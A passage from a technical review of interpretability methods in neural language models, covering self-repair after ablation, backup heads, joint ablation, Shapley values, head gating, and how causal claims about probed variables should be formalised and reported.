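where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct word's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

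A head's direct and total effects can differ widely, and neither is its "real" importance. If a head copies the subject's number to the verb's position, where later heads read it, its total effect may be large even though it has almost no direct effect. A head that writes the answer in the intact network may have a large direct effect but no total effect if self-repair is complete.

### The Hydra effect

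In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, a language model with 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced a layer's output at the last word with the same layer's output on each of 15 other prompts, and recorded how the direct effects of later layers changed.

Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score (logit) of the most probable word, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, a straight-line fit between the ablated layer's direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance. Some researchers had suspected that models learn this behaviour from dropout, a training method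 that randomly switches off parts of the network, but Chinchilla showed it even though its developers trained it without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads rather than whole layers, and used general text rather than factual prompts, with up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) per model. They found self-repair in the later layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

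Some of this repair is simple arithmetic. Before the output layer, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its overall size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller factor $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. For a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and feed-forward blocks run in parallel, the change is

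$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct word's logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$, so a 2% rescaling hides more than a third of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that rescaling restored 30% of the effect on average, on the words where a head had its largest direct effects.

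Some neurons also counteract a head's output and stop doing so when that output is removed. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, ablating the head lowers the logit by only $0.3x$.

Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about how repair affects finding circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest and tend to stand out even after partial repair. This is reasonable for a search over general text, but less reassuring for a probing study with one narrow set of sentences, where they accept that repair may be complete.

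### Backups and counterweights

The best-known case of backup heads is in GPT-2 small. Given the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads help the model predict "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that ablating all three lowered the margin between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers ablated the three heads and held the backups at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups had offset part of the loss. Ablating the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

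Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this is not an emergency system switching on. They studied true-or-false questions in four models from different families. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right answer. They set these neurons to a series of values instead of just deleting them. A dose $\lambda$ of $+1$ is the normal value, $-1$ is the value for the matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is the midpoint. They then measured the contribution $E_r$ of each later direction $r$.

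A backup that waits for a failure should do nothing until the signal is weak enough, and then respond. Ahmad and colleagues instead found roughly straight lines:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Of 81 directions, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The directions with negative slopes are called counterweights, because they oppose the main neurons' signal in normal operation and oppose it less as it weakens. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of the direction's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested on the name task also fitted the law, and all seven were counterweights.

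In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found similar opposition in unablated models. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to write a vector that partly reversed the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity between the two of about $-0.2$. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more. Removing the output made the next layer write in the missing direction instead. This effect was strongest in early layers, and Patrawala and colleagues note that it could be a separate mechanism. GPT-2 did not show the pattern of opposition, so the pattern can't fully explain self-repair.

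The counterweight account explains why repair is so common in networks that never lose components in normal use. The direct evidence for straight lines is still narrow, because it comes mostly from a single task at one word position and from directions chosen for their connection to words such as "true" and "false". If the account is right, a small drop can accurately measure a component's net effect even when both the component's own contribution and the opposition to it are large.

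### Ablating several components together

Joint ablation is the most direct way to find redundancy. For two components, one can compare the joint drop with the single drops:

$$I_{AB} = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B.$$

In the example, this interaction is $50 - 0 - 0 = +50$ points under the OR rule and $50 - 50 - 50 = -50$ points under the AND rule. Under the sum rule, it is zero when measured by margin but $+50$ points when measured by accuracy.

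With more components, the joint effect is the sum of the single effects plus an interaction for every pair, every triple and so on. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves this for replacements from an altered prompt. The interactions can be large. On the name task in GPT-2 small, replacing all 144 heads did less damage than replacing the 26 heads of the known circuit. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compared joint and summed effects for ten heads on three kinds of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The ratio was 0.96 for one kind and between 1.27 and 1.48 for the other two.

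Number agreement may be an easier case. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked heads once by replacing each in a normal run and once by restoring each in an altered run. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 for agreement sentences that differed in one word, but only 0.15 for the name task in GPT-2 medium. If many heads followed an OR or AND rule, the two agreement rankings should have differed more. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove that the interaction is limited by how far the change of prompt moves the activations. Zeroing a component can move its activations much further than changing "boy" to "boys" does, so this result may not carry over to zero ablation.

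One way to choose groups is top-$k$ ablation, which removes together the $k$ components with the largest single drops, as Lakretz and colleagues did in their Italian LSTMs. This works well when the components' effects roughly add. But if either of two components is enough on its own (an OR rule), both have single drops of zero and rank last. Ablating larger units doesn't always solve the problem. *Deneb-Vritra* reports that no single-layer knockout reproduced the effect of knocking out a four-layer window, because several layers read the same name.

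*Conditional Co-Ablation* describes a search that needs less computation when some important components are already known. The method measures each remaining head's ablation effect with the known heads present and again with them ablated, then ranks heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking scored 0.941 at finding the eight backups, where 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.40 when the researchers replaced the known heads with other sets of three heads whose ablation did similar damage, so the backups were specific to the heads they replaced.

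### Shapley values

Shapley values, from game theory, divide the total effect among the components. One adds the components back in a random order, records how much each improves performance when it returns, and averages over all orders. Let $v$ be the accuracy with only the listed components intact. For two components,

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(A) - v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(A, B) - v(B)].$$

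Under the OR rule, A's share is $\tfrac{1}{2}(100 - 50) + \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - 100) = 25$ points. Under the AND rule, it is $\tfrac{1}{2}(50 - 50) + \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - 50) = 25$ points. By symmetry B also gets 25, so the shares add up to the joint drop of 50. This improves on single ablation, which gives each redundant component zero under the OR rule. But the shares are the same under both rules, even though ablating one component lowers accuracy by 0 points under OR and 50 under AND, so one should report the interaction as well.

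Testing $n$ components one at a time takes $n$ ablations, testing all pairs takes $n(n-1)/2$, and exact Shapley values need all $2^n$ combinations. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, these are 144, 10,296 and about $2 \times 10^{43}$. Researchers can instead sample the orders in which heads are restored, but 1,000 orders would still take about 144,000 runs through the test set. Even with enough computing power, much of a head's Shapley value can come from networks very unlike the one under study. On average, half the other heads are missing when a head is restored, and a language model without 72 of its 144 heads may hardly work.

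### Causal Head Gating

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) avoid testing combinations of heads one by one by fitting a gate for every head at once. Each gate multiplies its head's output by a value between 0 (ablated) and 1 (unchanged). They keep the model's weights fixed and adjust the gates to make the correct text as probable as possible. A head that doesn't affect the task could end up with any gate value, so they fit the gates twice from the same starting point, once with a slight pressure toward 1, giving $G^+$, and once with a slight pressure toward 0, giving $G^-$.

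| Class of head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Expected result of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ | Worse performance |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1 - G^+$ | Better performance |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$ | No change |

Nam and colleagues applied this to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, repeating each fit with ten random seeds. Ablating heads in order of their scores, starting from the $G^+$ gates, changed the probability of the correct text in the expected direction for each class. But the set of facilitating heads depended heavily on the seed. The table gives the share of heads with a facilitation score of at least 0.5, as a range across the four models.

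| Task | In all ten fits | In at least one fit |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several sub-circuits that overlap little and are each sufficient for the task. This could happen under the OR rule, where pressure to close gates would shut either A or B, and the one left open would look essential in that fit. A head's class then depends on which other heads remain.

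Part of the contrast between the columns comes from combining ten fits. On syntax, about 26% of heads scored as facilitating. If every fit had picked that share at random, about 95% of heads would have appeared at least once in ten fits and practically none every time. The actual selections were more consistent than that, but still varied considerably between fits. Partly open gates also rescale heads, so a sufficient set of gates is not quite the same as a set of heads that can do the task unaided. Nam and colleagues note that the method doesn't show what a head computes.

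### What a null result can claim

A null result applies only to the component, intervention, dataset and measure that were tested, and changing any of them can change the result. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) ablated heads that seemed to help two Pythia models work out which sense of an ambiguous word applies. In the larger model, this reduced performance measured from some earlier layers slightly more than ablating comparison heads did, but the difference was gone by the last layer, where the model performed best. A measurement taken only at the last layer would be consistent both with the heads having no effect and with later layers compensating for their loss.

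What a small drop shows also depends on the number of test examples. Suppose an ablation turns 8 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right in a test of 200 sentences. Accuracy drops by 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from about $-2.7$ to $4.7$ points. The drop is not significant, but the data are consistent with a loss of 4 points as well as with no loss. If the same proportions held over 20,000 sentences, the interval would run from about 0.6 to 1.4 points, which would be clear evidence of a real but small drop.

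Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. If an ablation changes 7% of answers and truly lowers accuracy by 2 points, detecting the drop with 80% power takes about 1,400 sentences. Researchers who want to claim that a drop is negligible should decide in advance what size would matter, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the drop lies below it. More sentences reduce only the noise, so under the OR rule, ablating A alone would still cause no drop even with a million sentences.

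*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) reads too much into a null result. The researchers had identified a head in a chest X-ray model that seemed to respond to annotations on the image instead of the patient's anatomy. Zeroing it changed 4.9% of predictions on images with the misleading annotations and 5.2% on normal ones ($p = 0.340$). They reasoned that the signal might be weak or have backups, so they also zeroed two more suspected heads. The rates rose to 9.8% and 11.7%, again with no significant difference ($p = 0.532$), and they concluded that still more components encode the signal.

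Finding no effect from ablating the three heads together doesn't show redundancy, because we would expect the same result if the model made no use of the annotations. Joint ablation is evidence of redundancy when removing several heads together has an effect that removing each one alone does not. The test also had little power, since zeroing the first head changed only ten of 200 predictions. With 100 images in each group, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups' rates of changed predictions would extend about 6 points either way, which is more than the rates themselves.

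A null result is more convincing when several interventions agree and the researchers show that each one changed something in the model. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) tested a model of gene activity this way. The researchers masked the heads that best matched known gene regulation, flattened their attention patterns, and zeroed feed-forward blocks. All the interventions altered the model's internal representations, and disrupting the selected heads changed its outputs 23 times as much as disrupting random heads. Yet the prediction score stayed at 0.703 or 0.704 when the researchers flattened attention or zeroed the feed-forward blocks.

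This largely rules out an ablation that failed to run. It supports less strongly the paper's further claim that no subset of heads is likely to hold a concentrated signal, because the researchers tested only some subsets. The score might also barely move under such different interventions because it is insensitive to damage of any kind. Researchers could test for that by ablating a component already known to matter and checking that the same score falls.

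## How should the causal claim be formalised?

An accuracy drop is the effect of an intervention, which Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes from a correlation. In this notation, $do(c := a)$ means setting c to the value $a$ regardless of the input. Suppose c is a neuron that is usually near 1 for plural subjects. In any network that is good at agreement, the probability of a plural verb given $c = 1$ is high, even if no later layer uses the neuron's value, because most sentences on which c is 1 have plural subjects. The probability of a plural verb under $do(c := 1)$ is instead measured by forcing the neuron to 1 on every sentence, including those with singular subjects. It differs from the usual share of plural verbs only if the network responds to c.

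*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines this kind of intervention as replacing the function that computes a variable with a constant, as zero and mean ablation do.

### What an ablation estimates

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define an estimand as the quantity that would answer the question of interest if one could compute it exactly. For an ablation it is

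$$\tau_c = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[m(f(x), y_x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[m(f_{do(c := a)}(x), y_x)\big].$$

Here $D$ is the population of sentences, $y_x$ is the correct verb for sentence $x$, and $m$ is the measure. For accuracy, $m$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For resample ablation, $\tau_c$ is also an average over the random choice of $a$. The accuracy drop that a paper reports is an estimate of $\tau_c$ from a finite test set.

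The formula specifies the replacement value, the population and the measure, all of which papers often leave implicit, as Kousar and Zia note. The result can also depend on the strength of the intervention. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) tested how well a simplified version of a small digit classifier matched the original when both had some internal values swapped between two images. The two agreed 98.4% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 55.9% when the chance was 50%.

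Neither $\tau_c$ nor the simpler formula for the accuracy drop contains the probed variable Z. Geiger and colleagues' formal treatment of ablation also leaves it out. They model an ablation with three variables: the input, the output and a switch that records whether the ablation is on. As they point out, this model has no variable for the concept or the values it can take. It can represent "number erased" and "number not erased", but not "singular" and "plural".

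### Two networks with the same evidence

Combining the probe's accuracy with the accuracy drop does not fill the gap. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) makes a weaker version of this point with a network that adds three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$. Its three hidden neurons hold $i + j$, $i + j + k$ and $k$, and the output depends only on the neuron that holds the full sum. A probe recovers $i + j$ perfectly from the first neuron, even though that neuron has no effect on the output. Ablation would reveal this, because zeroing the neuron changes nothing. In the next example, ablation does not reveal the problem.

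Let component c carry two bits, $z$ and $w$. The bit $z$ is 1 if the subject is plural, and $w$ is 1 if the sentence is in the past tense. The bits are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A "number network" must classify whether the subject is plural, and outputs $z$. A "tense network" must classify whether the sentence is in the past tense, and outputs $w$.

A probe that copies the first bit of c recovers $z$ without error in both networks. Replacing c with a constant $(a_z, a_w)$ makes the number network always output $a_z$ and the tense network always output $a_w$, so each is right half the time.

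| | Probe accuracy for $z$ | Drop from ablating c | Answers that change if only $z$ in c flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number network | 100% | 50 points | 100% |
| Tense network | 100% | 50 points | 0% |

A quantity is identified if the evidence and the stated assumptions together allow only one value for it. Here the evidence is the same in both rows, but the network depends entirely on $z$ in one row and not at all in the other. Probe accuracy and accuracy drop therefore do not identify the network's use of Z. A larger test set would not help, because both numbers are already exact. A different constant would not help either, because every choice of $(a_z, a_w)$ gives the same drop.

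One might object that nobody would test a tense network to learn about number. But the same thing can happen on a task that does need number. Suppose another component, d, holds $z \oplus w$, which is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they match. A "detour network" outputs $w \oplus d$, taking $w$ from c. Since

$$w \oplus (z \oplus w) = z,$$

it gives the same answer as the number network on every sentence. The probe still reads $z$ perfectly from c. If c is set to $(a_z, a_w)$, the output becomes $a_w \oplus z \oplus w$, which is right only when $w = a_w$, so accuracy again falls by 50 points. Flipping $z$ in c changes nothing, because the detour network never reads that bit. It gets the subject's number by combining $w$ with d. So two networks can agree in their behaviour, in the contents of c, in probe accuracy and in accuracy drop, and still differ completely in whether they use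 the copy of Z in c.

### The claim that researchers want

When people say "the network uses Z as carried by c", most mean that if one changes Z in c and leaves everything else as it was, the output changes in the way that a stated high-level model predicts. A high-level model is a simple account of how the task works, such as "find the number of the subject and choose the verb form with that number".

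Write the activation of c as $(z, r)$, where $r$ is everything in c other than Z, and let $H$ be the high-level model. The estimand is then

$$\theta_c = P\big(f_{do(c := (z', r))}(x) = H_{do(Z := z')}(x)\big), \qquad z' \neq z.$$

$\theta_c$ is the share of cases in which altering c in the network gives the same answer as altering Z in $H$. It is 1 for the number network and 0 for the detour network. Unlike the definition of $\tau_c$, the definition of $\theta_c$ includes Z, which appears on both sides of the equation.

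The difficult part is $r$, because keeping "everything else" fixed is ambiguous until someone specifies what else there is. One can describe c by the pair $(z, w)$ or, with no loss of information, by the pair $(z, v)$, where $v = z \oplus w$. Flipping $z$ changes the tense network's answer if $v$ is held fixed, because $w$ must then flip too, but not if $w$ is held fixed. Since nothing inside c favours either description, the choice depends on which facts about the sentence the researcher wants to keep constant, and here tense is the obvious one. Joshi and colleagues make the related point that no one can test whether a model treats sentiment separately from topic without data in which one varies and the other does not.

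### The mediation version

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate variable. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, trace the idea to David Lewis's account of causation, in which one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. They propose mediation as a common framework for interpretability research.

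Take two sentences that differ only in the subject's number, such as $x$ = "the boy near the cars" and $x'$ = "the boys near the cars". Let $Y(x)$ be the network's output on $x$, and let $Y(x;\, c \leftarrow x')$ be its output on $x$ when c has the activation it would have on $x'$. The total effect of changing the subject and the indirect effect through c are

$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(x') - Y(x), \qquad \mathrm{IE} = Y(x;\, c \leftarrow x') - Y(x).$$

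The claim that c mediates the effect of number means that IE is a large share of TE. In the number network, changing the subject from singular to plural moves the output from 0 to 1. Setting only c's activation to its value for the plural sentence does the same, so IE and TE are both 1. In the detour network, TE is also 1, but IE is 0 because all of the effect runs through d. When only c's activation is changed, d keeps its value for the singular sentence and the output stays at 0.

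Calling an experiment a mediation analysis does not make it about Z, which enters only through the choice of inputs $x$ and $x'$. Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect as the change in a measure when the mediator takes an alternative value, usually one from an input with a different answer, an average over many inputs, or zero. When the value is zero, averaging the indirect effect over the test set gives the ablation estimand $\tau_c$.

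The main assumption is therefore that the two inputs differ in nothing else that c carries and the network uses. Suppose $x$ is singular and in the present tense, so its bits are $(0, 0)$, and $x'$ is plural and in the past, so its bits are $(1, 1)$. Putting c's activation from $x'$ into the detour network's run on $x$ gives $1 \oplus 0 = 1$, which is also its output on $x'$. IE then equals TE, and c appears to mediate the whole effect of number, although the network ignores the $z$ in c and the change in tense caused the effect.

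Mediation also assumes that mixing activations from two sentences does not trigger a pathway that the intact network does not use. Grant and colleagues call such triggering pernicious. IE, like an accuracy drop, depends on the choice of measure.

### The causal-abstraction version

Causal abstraction asks for more than an effect of the right size. It compares the network with the high-level model, intervention by intervention. The 2021 paper illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first computes the sum of the first two and stores it at some location L. To test this, Geiger and colleagues take a base input $(1, 2, 3)$ and a source input $(4, 5, 6)$:

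1. Run the network on the source and save the activation at L.
2. Run the network on the base, but put the saved activation at L.
3. Do the same to the high-level model. Its intermediate sum becomes $4 + 5 = 9$, so its output is $9 + 3 = 12$.
4. Check whether the network's output is also 12.

If the output had moved from 6 to 7, a mediation analysis would have shown an effect through L, but the interchange test would have failed because the hypothesis does not predict 7. The stricter test matters most for variables with many values, because when there are only two verb forms, a changed answer is usually the predicted one.

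For the subject's number, the interchange condition is

$$f_{do(c := h_c(x'))}(x) = H_{do(Z := Z(x'))}(x) \quad \text{for all } x, x',$$

where $h_c(x')$ is the activation of c on the source and $Z(x')$ is the number of the source's subject. Real networks rarely satisfy this for every pair, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the two sides agree. The number network scores 100%. The detour network outputs $w' \oplus z \oplus w$, where $w'$ comes from the source, and this equals the predicted $z'$ for half of all pairs.

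For a binary variable, a component with no role at all would score 50%. Swapping it never changes the network's answer, which matches $H$'s prediction whenever the two subjects in a pair have the same number. The 2021 paper therefore singles out the pairs for which the intervention changes the high-level model's output. When only the $z$ in c is swapped, the detour network scores 50% over all pairs but 0% over those with different numbers.

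Swapping only $z$ requires knowing where in $c$ it is. A component may mix the two bits, so that each neuron contains some of both. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, two neurons hold two bits rotated by 20 degrees, so swapping one neuron would change both bits a little. A distributed interchange intervention undoes the rotation, swaps one coordinate, and rotates back. Researchers have to learn the rotation from examples, which adds an assumption. Lin and Liu (2026) warn that a high score can reflect an alignment that the search procedure itself created.

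The condition also takes the high-level model as given, and a simple model makes the test easy to pass. Suppose $H$ contains only the subject's number and the verb. Swapping every activation in a layer makes the network answer exactly as it does on the source, which is what $H$ predicts, so any network that can do the task will pass with the whole layer as c. A richer model would take the number from the source but keep the tense of the base, as in "greeted" against "greets". Swapping the whole layer would then fail because it would also carry over the source's tense. The more $H$ requires to stay the same, the more a pass shows about Z in particular.

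### Why neither version shows that c is the only place

Suppose c passes the subject's number to a later component e, and the output depends on e. Swapping either component flips the verb. Both mediate the whole effect and satisfy the interchange condition, so neither result can show that its component is the unique location of Z. Parallel components raise the same problem, since several may each be enough to carry the number. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book-length treatment, warns that a successful swap does not prove a unique cause and that a failed one does not prove irrelevance.

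Uniqueness depends on all the other components, and even testing each of them separately generally doesn't show whether one component's effect depends on another. Suppose that swapping head B raises the margin for the right verb by 0.5. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that swapping heads one at a time generally cannot test whether B still contributes 0.5 after an earlier head A has changed.

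Their argument is short in the simplest case. Summarise the outputs of A and B by single numbers $a$ and $b$, with normal values $a_0$ and $b_0$, and suppose that B responds to A along a straight line, $b = ma + k$. Changing A alone moves the network along that line. Changing B alone leaves $a = a_0$. Now take any account of how the output depends on the two heads and add the term

$$\lambda\,(a - a_0)(b - ma - k).$$

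The interaction term with coefficient $\lambda$ is zero in both experiments, so accounts with different values of $\lambda$ fit all the data equally well. Their predictions differ when both heads change at once. Among polynomials of degree at most three, such undetectable terms make up 30.0% of the dimensions of the space of possible accounts with two heads and 71.4% with five.

The remedy is to change A and then measure B's effect again. Let $b'$ be the replacement value for B and $a'$ the one for A. The quantity to report is

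$$[Y(a', b') - Y(a', b_0)] - [Y(a_0, b') - Y(a_0, b_0)],$$

which is zero if B's effect carries over. How much this matters in practice is an open question. For one pair of heads in the GPT-2 small circuit that chooses between names, Kadu and colleagues found that B's effect changed by a median of only 2.6% of its typical size, a result they treat as exploratory.

### Does the claim need counterfactual evidence?

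In 2026 two position papers argued that interpretability research routinely claims more than its methods can deliver. Joshi and colleagues base their argument on Pearl's ladder of causation, which has three rungs. Applied to agreement, they are:

- Association: do the activations of c go together with plural verbs?
- Intervention: does setting c to some value change how often the model picks a plural verb?
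- Counterfactual: on this particular sentence, would the model have picked the other verb if c had been different?

Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder does not support claims on a higher one. A probe gives associational evidence and an ablation gives interventional evidence. A phrase such as "this is the mechanism for agreement" implies more, namely that the behaviour would not have occurred without component c and that no other mechanism would have produced it. Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the counterfactual rung and treat uniqueness as a further requirement, which is met by ruling out alternatives within a defined class of mechanisms.

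Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers in a pilot study. For each claim, they recorded which rung of the causal ladder the method reaches and which rung the wording suggests, using common verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" as a guide. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. That figure depends on how one reads the verbs, since some authors may use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can predict the variable. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this, and attribute the mismatch more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

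Their argument is stronger for claims about variables than for claims about components. They write the necessity of a component set $S$ for an input $x_0$ as

$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0),$$

which compares the output on one input with and without the ablation. A researcher can observe both by running the same input twice. Joshi and colleagues reply in advance that one must still specify what stays fixed, for instance whether later components may recompute their outputs. But that is a choice to report, and it does not make the counterfactual unobservable.

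A counterfactual about the variable, such as "Would the model have output 'greet' if it had represented the subject as plural?", has no answer until someone has established which change to the activations amounts to representing the subject as plural. This again requires choosing $r$ and $H$, and running the network more times does not settle that choice.

### Disclosing identification assumptions

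Lin and Liu ask for less. They do not require any particular kind of evidence, only that a paper with a causal claim should state the assumptions under which its evidence supports the claim. They take the norm from econometrics, where a paper on the effect of a policy is expected to say why the people affected are comparable with those who were not. Their proposal has five parts:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
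2. If it is causal, name the strategy that identifies the effect.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing them.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the result would change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if the main assumptions fail.

Lin and Liu list three assumptions for probing. Causal locality means that the relevant information sits in the component or small subspace under study. Intervention completeness means that the ablation removes all of that information. Behavioural sufficiency means that the change in behaviour reflects only the concept being tested. The two-bit example satisfies locality and completeness, since c holds $z$ and the ablation removes it. Only behavioural sufficiency fails, in both the tense network and the detour network. Yet Lin and Liu's summary of what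 an ablation effect leaves untested includes only locality and completeness, illustrated with a misleading null result. It omits behavioural sufficiency, which is the main concern for someone who has found a large drop.

They audited ten hand-picked papers to show that researchers leave such assumptions out. The sample covers circuit discovery, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, and includes Canby and colleagues' work on completeness and selectivity.

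| Question | Result in ten papers |
|---|---|
| Section on identification assumptions? | None had one; six discussed assumptions in part, four not at all |
| Test that could falsify an assumption? | None had a full test; three had a partial one |
| Validation score used as causal support, with no separate statement of assumptions? | Five did this, three did it in part, two did not |

The two papers that kept validation and identification separate, one by Canby and colleagues, were both written to criticise existing methods. Only one person coded the papers, and a hand-picked sample of ten cannot show how common the omission is, as Lin and Liu acknowledge.

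They then had two people code 30 papers. Again, no paper counted as having a section dedicated to assumptions, and between 19 and 26 used a validation score in place of an assumption, depending on how the coders' disagreements are settled. This larger audit is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, and an abstract rarely shows whether the paper has such a section. The coders also agreed only modestly on how much a paper disclosed (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts, though. The two-bit example shows that a probe and an ablation support a claim about Z only with a further assumption, which readers can judge only if the paper states it.

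### Is this too strict for exploratory work?

Some researchers think interpretability should be judged by whether it works. In a version of this view that Joshi and colleagues discuss, Nanda and colleagues propose choosing practical tasks on which success would mean progress towards the real goal, and judging methods by their results on those tasks. If steering along a direction in activation space reliably changes how often a model refuses requests, an engineer may not care whether that direction is "the refusal variable". Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative about other settings only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test and fail elsewhere. They cite probes that stop working on new data and edits to a model's knowledge that disappear when someone paraphrases the question. But they concede that success on a test task alone might be enough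 for exploration.

Lin and Liu consider three objections. The first is that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. They answer that the norm covers only papers that use causal language, and that others can describe their findings without it. This answer helps ablation studies less, because "ablating c lowered accuracy" is already a causal claim about c, though such a paper can still avoid a causal claim about Z. The second objection is that formal disclosure may be premature in a young field, to which they reply that they prescribe no particular theory of causation. The third is that lists of assumptions will turn into boilerplate. They suggest that reviewers look for assumptions that could turn out false, but this depends on reviewers having the time and knowledge to recognise them.

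The objection about exploratory work is a good reason to require fewer experiments, but a much weaker reason to accept loose wording. A researcher who scans 144 heads for candidates should not have to run joint interventions on all of them, or prove a theorem about identifiability, before reporting which heads look promising. But writing "ablating this head lowered accuracy by 20 points, and a probe can read number from it" takes no extra experiments, and it gives the next researcher a more accurate starting point than "this head is responsible for number".

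### Checking results while they come in

Researchers have to estimate even a well-defined quantity from a finite number of runs, and they often check the results as they arrive and stop when these seem clear. An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance, so it is misleading if they stop when the results look favourable. Asiaee proposes confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often researchers check the results. For a score between 0 and 1, the simplest fixed-size interval extends 4.3 percentage points either way after 1,000 runs, and the simplest sequence extends 9.5. A sequence that adapts to how much the scores vary needs far fewer runs. It took 102 runs to confirm that one GPT-2 small circuit restored at least 90% of normal behaviour, compared with 1,875 for the simple sequence. Asiaee suggests adding a Bonferroni correction when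 testing many components. Confidence sequences don't solve the identification problem, and in the two-bit example they would just give a very precise estimate of a 50-point drop.

### Rewriting an overclaimed sentence

Suppose a paper states: "Head 5 in layer 9 is causally responsible for grammatical number." If its evidence is a probe and an ablation, the paper can name the component, the intervention, the population and the measure, but it has no contrast between singular and plural to report. Suppose the researchers have also swapped the head's output between matched sentences, with the invented results below. They could then write:

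> We built 1,000 pairs of sentences like "the boy near the cars" and "the boys near the cars", which differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. At the last word before the verb, we replaced the output of head 5 in layer 9 with its output on the other sentence of the pair. The model's preferred verb form changed to match the other subject in 71% of pairs (95% confidence interval 68% to 74%). We conclude that on sentences of this kind, the model uses the subject number carried by this head to choose the verb form. This assumes that the head's two outputs within a pair differ in nothing else that affects the verb, and that mixing activations from the two sentences does not trigger a pathway that the intact model leaves unused. Other components may also carry the number.

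## Which experiments can support the stronger claim?

An ablation alone can't show what information the network took from head 5, so the rewritten claim about that head rests on a swap between two sentences. To test whether a set of components produces a behaviour, Barez and colleagues recommend ablating the set, replacing everything outside it with reference activations, swapping its activations between inputs that call for different behaviour, and measuring the effect on other behaviours. The most useful experiments for a claim about Z put a chosen activation into the network and check whether the output changes as predicted.

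### Restoring a component's own activation

Restoration shows at which words the network needs a component:

1. Run the network on "the boy near the cars" and save c's activation at every word.
2. Run it again with c ablated at every word, and record the damage $D$.
3. Run it a third time with c ablated, but put the saved activation back at some of the words, and record the remaining damage $D'$.

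The share of the damage repaired is $(D - D')/D$. Restoring c at every word undoes the ablation, so only a partial restoration is informative. If c carries the subject's number to the verb, restoring it from "boy" onwards should repair nearly all the damage. In a longer sentence with words before "boy", restoring c only at those words should repair nothing, because the network has not yet processed the subject. If this repairs as much damage as restoring c from "boy" onwards, the damage had another cause.

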